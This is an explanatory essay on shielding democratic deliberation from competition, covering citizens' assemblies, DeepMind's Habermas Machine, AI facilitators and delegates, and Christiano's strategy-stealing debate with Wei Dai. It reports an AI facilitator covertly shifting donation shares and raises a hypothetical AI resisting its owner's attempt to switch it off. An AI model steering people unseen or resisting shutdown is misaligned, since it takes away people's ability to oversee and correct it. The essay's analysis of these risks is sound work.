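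Comparing assembly members with everyone else can mislead, because people who agree to join may already be more interested in politics. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* avoids this problem by using the lottery for Lisbon's assembly as a natural experiment. Two full-day sessions increased members' political knowledge and their belief that government responds to people like them. A brief summarised in People Powered's *Research shows citizens’ assemblies strengthen democratic participation* covers 66 studies in 24 countries and reports similar gains, along with less polarisation. People Powered promotes participatory democracy, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

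Talking to other people may reduce partisan disagreement in a way that talking to an AI doesn't. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with six language models to earlier deliberative polls on the same questions. The gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's opinion narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't narrow in the AI conversations. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the polls also gave people briefings and access to experts, so talking to other participants may not explain all of the narrowing.

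None of this shows that assemblies reach better decisions, since people can learn a lot, disagree less and still be wrong. The evidence also covers only the members. In *Small-scale deliberation and mass democracy*, Van der Does and Jacquet review 60 studies of lasting effects on members and of effects on everyone else, and they call the evidence for most of these effects tentative. If the town still holds a vote, only 30 of its 1,000 people will have had some protection from the campaigns. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, but the change needed a referendum, which the Yes side won in 2018 after an ordinary, hard-fought campaign.

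### Who chooses the facts

Someone still has to write the group's briefing. If Bob wrote it, the 30 members might read only his four studies, and a ban on outside leaflets would also keep out one that listed the other six. Protecting a group from outside persuasion therefore makes control of its internal process more valuable.

*What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* sets out the sceptics' case that skilled facilitation, prepared information and expert testimony, which are meant to make assemblies work, could also let elites steer them. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, found little guidance for organisers on some of the problems that expert witnesses raise. Influence can also begin before experts are chosen. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* reports that the remits and designs of Ireland's assemblies changed over a decade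 to suit the conflicting interests of the people around them. The British and French climate assemblies both began from a fixed policy target, so members discussed how to reach it more than whether to do so.

At an online assembly on COVID-19 restrictions in Finland in March 2021, researchers found no systematic effect of the experts' fields or speaking order on members' views. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that members don't just follow whoever spoke last. It provides little evidence about an assembly whose organisers leave one side out altogether.

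The Dutch climate assembly of 2025 let its members decide, as far as possible, which experts to hear. This takes power away from the organisers, but members can't ask for a study they have never heard of. Alice's town could have Alice and Bob each check the briefing before anyone else reads it. She would add the six studies, and he would add the effect on traffic past the school. The town would then rely on two competitors to guard its protected setting against misleading omissions, roughly as a court does.

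### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and human facilitators can handle only so many people. A team at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, named after Habermas, to write a statement that a divided group could accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran the experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each question took about 15 minutes:

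1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if the participants had voted, and showed them the leading drafts.
5. Participants ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
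6. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and participants ranked these too.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's first statements with ones written by human mediators, who were ordinary participants given some training and promised a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two-thirds of the time. The first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers (29 per cent), and the revised ones gave them somewhat more weight (36 per cent).

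The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, and the gap grew by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't rise in a comparison group whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But its members never talked to each other either, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine does better than a conversation. Rounds in which the human mediator's statement won seemed to produce similar convergence, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than the AI.

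Because participants write only to the mediator, Bob can't make Alice feel guilty or remind her what the neighbours think, but she also can't ask him questions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose the relationships people build in person. The mediator also doesn't check facts, so if several participants had read only Bob's four studies and were misled in the same way, it could repeat their mistake in a balanced statement.

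The machine also works much like the persuasive AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Both draft many messages, predict how people will react to each and send the one they predict will do best. The machine looks for a statement the whole group will endorse, counting each member equally, while the persuasive AI looks for one that moves a single listener its way. That difference is important, but participants can't see the setting that determines it. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had pulled groups towards one side. A town that adopted such a system would need someone to keep checking that this was still true.

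Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by the scholar Volpe that a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) replies that common ground need not mean agreement. A statement might record that the group agrees the street is dangerous but disagrees about who should pay to fix it. That would help Alice and Bob by letting them argue only about who should pay.

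The same paper suggests a way to include a whole town. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that the AI had made up.

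### What later tests of AI mediators found

Newer studies put an AI into live group discussions, where it helps most when each member holds facts that the others need. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups with none, while human facilitators made no clear difference. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether an AI facilitator also improved groups' choices. With each of two versions of the AI, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) picked the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups on their own.

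The results look worse when there is no right answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations totaling $7,200 among charities. Each group had five minutes to talk. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI was steering it.

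Parisi and colleagues found the steering in an exploratory analysis, and nobody had told the AI to favour a charity. The finding is still a warning for anyone who hopes to protect deliberation by having an AI facilitate it. Alice can be wary of Bob's AI persuader because it belongs to Bob, but she has less reason to be wary of a facilitator. Some people are wary anyway. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it.

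### Letting an AI deliberate in one's place

An AI could also take Alice's place in the discussion. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where this happens. Each user's AI interviews her, keeps notes on her views, joins discussions while she is away and ranks the statements that other people's AIs propose. She can correct anything it has said, and a weekly email shows her the action most likely to have misrepresented her.

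The AIs' opinions were more alike when they wrote from their notes alone (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when they first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, but it suggests that the AIs were partly giving the model's view instead of the user's.

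*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a related problem from 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, on topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents were as respectful as people and justified their views just as well. But they began with about a third of the diversity of a human group, and their views moved further apart as they talked, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Telling the agents to play different characters didn't fix this.

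If everyone in town sent an AI built on the same model, the outcome could depend on the company that trained it. That company won its position by competing, so the town's judgment would again be tied to the competition.

### Leaving the competition to AI

Christiano's main proposal is instead to delegate the competition to AIs, so that Alice and Bob can take as long as they need to think. He expects their thinking to be slow. He writes that the moral changes we best understand and trust involve people talking, refining their norms a little at a time and raising new generations. Someone who took that long would lose everything in an ordinary competition, so her AI has to compete on her behalf while she thinks.

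Whether deliberation can be shielded from competition depends on the strategy-stealing assumption (Christiano, 2019). The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then be guaranteed to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

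Christiano's looser assumption is that people could have an aligned AI do whatever a misaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain influence over the future. If misaligned systems began with 1 per cent of the world's resources and people with 99, people would end up with about 99 per cent. They could settle their values and decide how to use the influence later, because money and security are useful for almost any purpose.

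Wei Dai doubted that deliberation can be shielded from competition. He argued that if Alice misjudges a risk or can't follow a clever plan, an AI that defers to her must either overrule her or fall behind a misaligned AI, which isn't limited by her mistakes. Christiano answered that Alice would tell her AI to make money and keep it under her control, and would leave the strategy to the AI rather than give it narrow orders such as starting a car company. Dai thought Christiano was using a narrow idea of Alice's wishes when he argued that the AI was safe and a broad one when he argued that it could compete.

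Christiano accepted that the assumption can fail in other ways. Some people won't care about the distant future, and some will give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. If the assumption holds, Alice can stop working on her image, her income and her defences without losing her share. But she depends on a system whose decisions she can't check, and she loses the discipline that competition imposes on people who reason badly.

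### Attacks on what the owner wants

Nothing in this arrangement protects Alice's mind. Suppose her AI has built up £1 million for her. If Bob can persuade her to spend it his way, he gets the use of it all without having to outcompete her AI. Even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth £10,000 to him. If her AI doubles the fortune, the same chance is worth £20,000, so the better her AI does, the more other people will spend on changing her mind.

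Having an aligned AI doesn't help Alice, because it tries to do what she wants and Bob has changed what she wants. Copying a misaligned AI's strategy doesn't help much either. Alice's AI can imitate the way it makes money, but if a misaligned AI with no owner attacks Alice's values, her AI has no owner's values to attack in return.

A person's AI could refuse to act on any large change in her views until a year had passed. By then, most of the effect of a single conversation would have faded. But a patient attacker would keep talking to her, and the rule would also delay action on changes she had good reasons for.

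The reader who pointed out to Christiano that the owner's intentions could become a target also worried that Alice may not know what she wants. When the competition becomes strange enough, her AI will face choices she has never thought about, such as whether to accept a military alliance with somebody else's AI. It can ask her, but she would have to deliberate to answer, and the competition would determine which questions she considered and how long she had. Or it can predict what she would say after long reflection, but then the AI is doing the deliberating. The reader expected rivals to look for moves that their opponents had no way of thinking about, and the owners to be overwhelmed quickly.

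Dai noticed a related difficulty with the second option. An AI that follows what it thinks Alice would want on reflection might believe that she would want it to keep running, and resist when she tries to switch it off. Christiano replied that on reflection she would want to be able to correct it. That is plausible, but her control would then depend on the AI predicting this correctly.

### Deliberating apart

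If the danger comes from talking, Alice and Bob could deliberate separately. Christiano suggests they might do this, perhaps for a very long time, and reconvene when both are ready. They could still trade while apart, but Bob couldn't exploit Alice's fears, and neither would need to get cleverer quickly to protect themselves from the other.

The downside is that they would stop learning from each other. In the earlier example of ten studies, each study doubles or halves the odds that closing a street hurts its shops. Suppose Alice has seen five of them, one supporting the claim and four opposing it, and Bob has seen the other five, three supporting it and two opposing it.

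| | Studies for | Studies against | Probability that closures hurt shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 1 | 4 | 11% |
| Bob alone | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Both together | 4 | 6 | 20% |

Alice and Bob can each reason perfectly on their own and stay at 11 and 67 per cent, however long they spend. Each could find published studies in a library, but Alice wouldn't learn there what Bob sees from his bakery at four in the morning, and Bob wouldn't learn what it's like to walk a child down that street. They would also each lose an opponent and, if Mercier and Sperber are right, have nobody to point out their biases.

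Alice could withdraw with people she trusts rather than alone, as Dai expects people to do if persuasion becomes powerful enough. Members of each group would still benefit from talking to each other, but the groups might diverge so much that they had little left to discuss with one another.

### Coming back together

After a long separation, Bob can't tell whether Alice has spent the time thinking about the street or working out how to manipulate him. Christiano thinks that if either has turned hostile, negotiating in good faith could be very hard until technology stops advancing. He offers two remedies, which he calls exotic.

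One option is for Alice and Bob to share the details of their histories. If Bob could see how Alice had reached her views, he could check that she got there by honest reasoning. This protects him only if the record is complete, because otherwise she could choose what to show him, just as he chose four studies. A complete record of several years would be too long for him to read, so he would need an AI to read it for him. The record would also reveal exactly which arguments had moved her in the past, which would be very useful to a manipulator.

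The other option is for each of them to join a new community, built for the purpose, whose origins both sides can verify. Bob might trust someone who had spent ten years among people he had reason to trust. But those people would influence Alice too, and she would be leaving the people she had chosen to think with. Whoever designed the community would have power similar to that of someone who writes an assembly's briefing, and would have it for years.

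### When the balance of power shifts

The competition goes on while Alice and Bob talk. If one of them wins before they have agreed to respect each other's wishes, the winner no longer needs the agreement. If they rush to finish in time, they may have to settle for a way of deliberating that neither would have chosen.

Christiano calls his suggestions here "pretty weird". Alice and Bob could quickly make a minimal agreement to isolate themselves from news of the competition until they reach a better agreement. This resembles sequestering a jury, except that Alice and Bob would be shutting out news of their own fortunes. Or they could agree that, long after the competition ends, someone will predict what they would have decided if they had never learned who won, and divide the resources accordingly.

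Christiano also imagines that the winner could simulate what the loser would have done with the same power. If Alice thought she might be in a simulation Bob was running to test her generosity, she would have a reason to be generous. Such a simulation requires enormous technical progress and a winner already curious about fairness. He says he is less worried about shifts in power than about persuasion.

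### Who would resist

Any arrangement of this kind helps some people at the expense of others, and Christiano doesn't expect the politics to be simple. It would disadvantage people who can buy advertisements or shout loudest, as well as anyone whose values benefit from the competition itself. He gives the example of people who want something from Earth to spread through the universe and don't much mind what it is. Fierce competition would probably get them what they want.

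People who agree that deliberation should be shielded from competition may still fight over how to do it. A pause in all competition would make a lead in AI or weapons less valuable, so the side that was ahead would probably prefer to keep competing and protect deliberation some other way. In Alice's town, a six-month ban on campaigning would suit whichever side had the worse AI. An assembly might suit the side whose case takes longer to explain, while a quick vote might suit the other side. Each side could sincerely argue that its choice would make deliberation better, and the town would have to debate these arguments before it had a protected place to do so.

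Christiano suggested these remedies but didn't claim that any of them would work. He wrote that he didn't fully expect it to be possible to decouple competition from deliberation completely when it comes to persuasion, and he wished that "we had a better story about how to deliberate well in light of that".
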